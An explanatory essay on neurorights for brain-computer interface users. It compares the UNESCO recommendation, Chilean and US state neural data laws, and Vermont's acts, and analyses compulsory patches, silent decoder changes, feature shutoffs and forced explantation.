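UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It sets out principles on mental integrity and cognitive liberty. According to *Consent in flux*, it also calls for mechanisms to continue users' care and support after research ends. The Recommendation doesn't bind governments, so a patient can't use it to compel a company to maintain her implant.

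| Text | Data | Changes to a device | Refusal | Loss of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes | In principle, through physical and mental integrity | Not expressly | No |
| Emotiv ruling | Yes | No, though authorities had to examine the headset | Research use of data | No |
| Neural data laws of Colorado, California, Connecticut and Montana, and Vermont's S.71 | Yes | No | Some collection or use of data | No |
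| Vermont's Act 101 | Yes | Unauthorised manipulation of brain activity | Right to change a decision about neurotechnology | Not in its list of rights |
| MIND Act (proposed) | A study only | No direct rules | No | No |
| UNESCO recommendation (not binding) | Yes | In principle, through mental integrity | In principle, through cognitive liberty | Yes, after research |

### A compulsory security patch

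Suppose the maker of a speech BCI finds that someone nearby could alter the device's output. The maker installs a patch overnight in every user's device and gives users no way to decline it.

Mental privacy is a reason to install the patch if the flaw also exposes recordings, and state laws that require companies to secure neural data give the maker another reason to do so. Cognitive liberty is a reason to ask for consent first. Mental integrity, as Ienca and Andorno define it, probably doesn't forbid the patch, because it neither manipulates neural signals nor does harm if it works. The closest legal support for refusal is Vermont's right to change one's decision about neurotechnology, though a court might read that only as a right to stop using the BCI altogether.

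The user has a good claim to choose the time, at least. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 10,000 a year (an invented figure), waiting a week would carry a risk of about

1 / (10,000 × 52) = 1 in 520,000

The published rate of complete failure for earlier St. Jude pacemaker updates was about 1 in 33,000. If updates to her BCI failed completely at a similar rate, it would be sensible to wait until a carer was present. Waiting would be riskier if attackers had already begun to use the flaw.

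### A silent model change

Suppose the maker replaces the decoder on its server without telling anyone, and a user's decoded speech becomes less accurate. This is a serious change for her, but the original neurorights cover it poorly. The maker hasn't obtained any new data, so it hasn't invaded her mental privacy. Her neurons are firing as before, so it hasn't manipulated her neural signals or altered the brain function behind her preferences.

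If a decoder counts as part of a user's mind, replacing it without her consent could violate her mental integrity. *Consent in flux* cites Cassinadri and Ienca, who argue that Leggett's implant had become part of her extended cognitive system. But to rule for the user on this basis, a court would have to accept a disputed theory of what counts as part of the mind. A duty to notify her would be easier to enforce.

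Without notice, she might also blame herself. One participant in Kögel's interviews assumed that poor concentration had caused a wrong command, and said, "I got cross with myself".

The right to free will could apply if the new model influenced what the user said. For example, a language model might start suggesting "I'm fine" first whenever a carer asked about pain, and a tired user might choose it too often. She would not know about the influence, but if nobody intended it, it is unclear whether the foundation's definition would count it as manipulation.

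### A feature removed for non-payment

Suppose a user pays a monthly fee for a BCI function that sends text messages, and the maker switches it off after she misses two payments. None of the neural data laws gives her a clear right to have it restored, because the dispute isn't about her recordings. Cognitive liberty offers her little help as long as it mainly protects the right to refuse neurotechnology, because she wants to keep using it.

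If the maker offered to restore the function in return for her recordings, the data laws could matter, because several require consent. Her consent could hardly be called free if refusing meant losing her only way to contact people.

A maker may fairly charge for an optional extra, such as a choice of synthetic voices, but it has a weaker case for switching off a speech function that was included when the patient agreed to surgery. Many US states limit when utilities can disconnect customers with serious medical conditions. A similar rule for implants could require notice, a grace period and continued basic communication, which would protect patients more directly than a general right to free will.

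### Forced explantation

Existing law protects a competent adult most strongly when she refuses surgery to remove her implant. Her right to bodily integrity already forbids the operation, whatever her trial's consent form said about removal. Cassinadri and Ienca argue that removing a BCI against someone's wishes would also violate her mental integrity and psychological continuity. Those rights describe her loss better than bodily integrity does, but she doesn't need them to stop the surgery.

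Pressure to give up an implant is harder to prevent, because a sponsor may leave the decision to a participant while telling her that nobody will monitor the device or replace its battery. *Consent in flux* recommends treating withdrawal from research and removal of the device as separate decisions. If the brain-computer interface has become part of how she acts, an ethics committee would start by presuming that she can keep it, then consider safety, her wishes and whether anyone could support the implant.

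Under this procedure, removal should go ahead when keeping the BCI is "unsafe or infeasible". This last condition could defeat the proposal, because a company could make keeping the BCI infeasible by withdrawing support. The presumption therefore needs a support plan, and a committee should never treat lack of support as permission to operate on someone who still refuses.

*Consent in flux* also raises the concern that public price lists encourage removal. China's Hubei province lists a fee of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI but has no corresponding arrangement for keeping one after a trial. The fee itself is harmless, since hospitals need a way to charge for removing infected implants, but the lack of an arrangement for continued care is a stronger objection.

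### Do existing rights already suffice?

The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argues that existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought can deal with many of the threats that neurorights address. Forced explantation is an example that supports his argument. New rights also take years to interpret, while courts and regulators already enforce health and consumer law.

One reply is that existing rights mainly protect bodies and records. *Consent in flux* reports an argument by Li, a Chinese scholar, that rights to bodily integrity and privacy may not cover some threats to mental integrity. Li looks for protection within China's existing civil law, however, so the argument supports wider protection but doesn't require a new human right.

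Neither bodily integrity nor mental privacy and mental integrity, as defined in the neurorights proposals, clearly cover a change to the decoder made without telling the user. The user mainly needs to know that the decoder changed and be able to get the old one back. Lawmakers could require both in the rules for medical devices without deciding where a person's mind ends.

### Are the new rights too vague?

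The definition of neural data varies by state. Connecticut covers information from measuring the central nervous system, according to *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025). Montana also includes the peripheral nervous system, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Some cochlear implants let an audiologist record the response of the auditory nerve, which is peripheral, so Montana's definition would cover that recording but Connecticut's apparently wouldn't. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* examines how lawmakers can draw a clear boundary when almost anything might reveal mental activity.

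The right to psychological continuity raises a deeper difficulty, because a brain stimulator that relieves years of depression may also change a patient's habits, preferences and relationships, and she may be delighted with the changes. Ienca and Andorno can answer that the right forbids only changes without consent. But then most disputes will be about what the patient consented to, and the right won't help a judge decide whether a clause about "software updates" was specific enough.

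Broad rights can still be useful. Courts have applied rights such as privacy to technologies the drafters hadn't imagined, and Chile's judges decided Girardi's case under a new, general amendment. Implant makers and patients also need narrower rules, because an engineer can't tell from the words "mental integrity" whether an update needs a notice.

### Could a right to refuse patches endanger the user?

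A patient who refuses a security patch may leave her implant open to an attack that she can't detect. If her device connects to a shared server, an attacker might be able to use it to reach other patients. She may misunderstand the risk, or refuse because an earlier update made her decoder worse.

These are good reasons to limit the right, but they don't justify abolishing it. Competent adults can refuse medical treatment even when refusal may kill them, and a patch can itself make an implant fail. The argument for compulsion is stronger when other people are in danger. Even then, the maker could block an unpatched device from its server while leaving the device's offline functions working.

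A workable right would let the user refuse a new decoder and still receive security patches for a stated period. She could postpone a patch, or refuse it after someone had explained the risk, provided that her refusal endangered only herself. If an update made the device worse for her, the maker would have to restore the earlier function without removing the security patches.

The maker would bear the cost of supporting both versions, so the overlap couldn't be unlimited. Two years might be enough for a redesigned app. Someone who speaks through a decoder may need longer, and the maker shouldn't be allowed to withdraw the old version until it has shown that she can use the new one.
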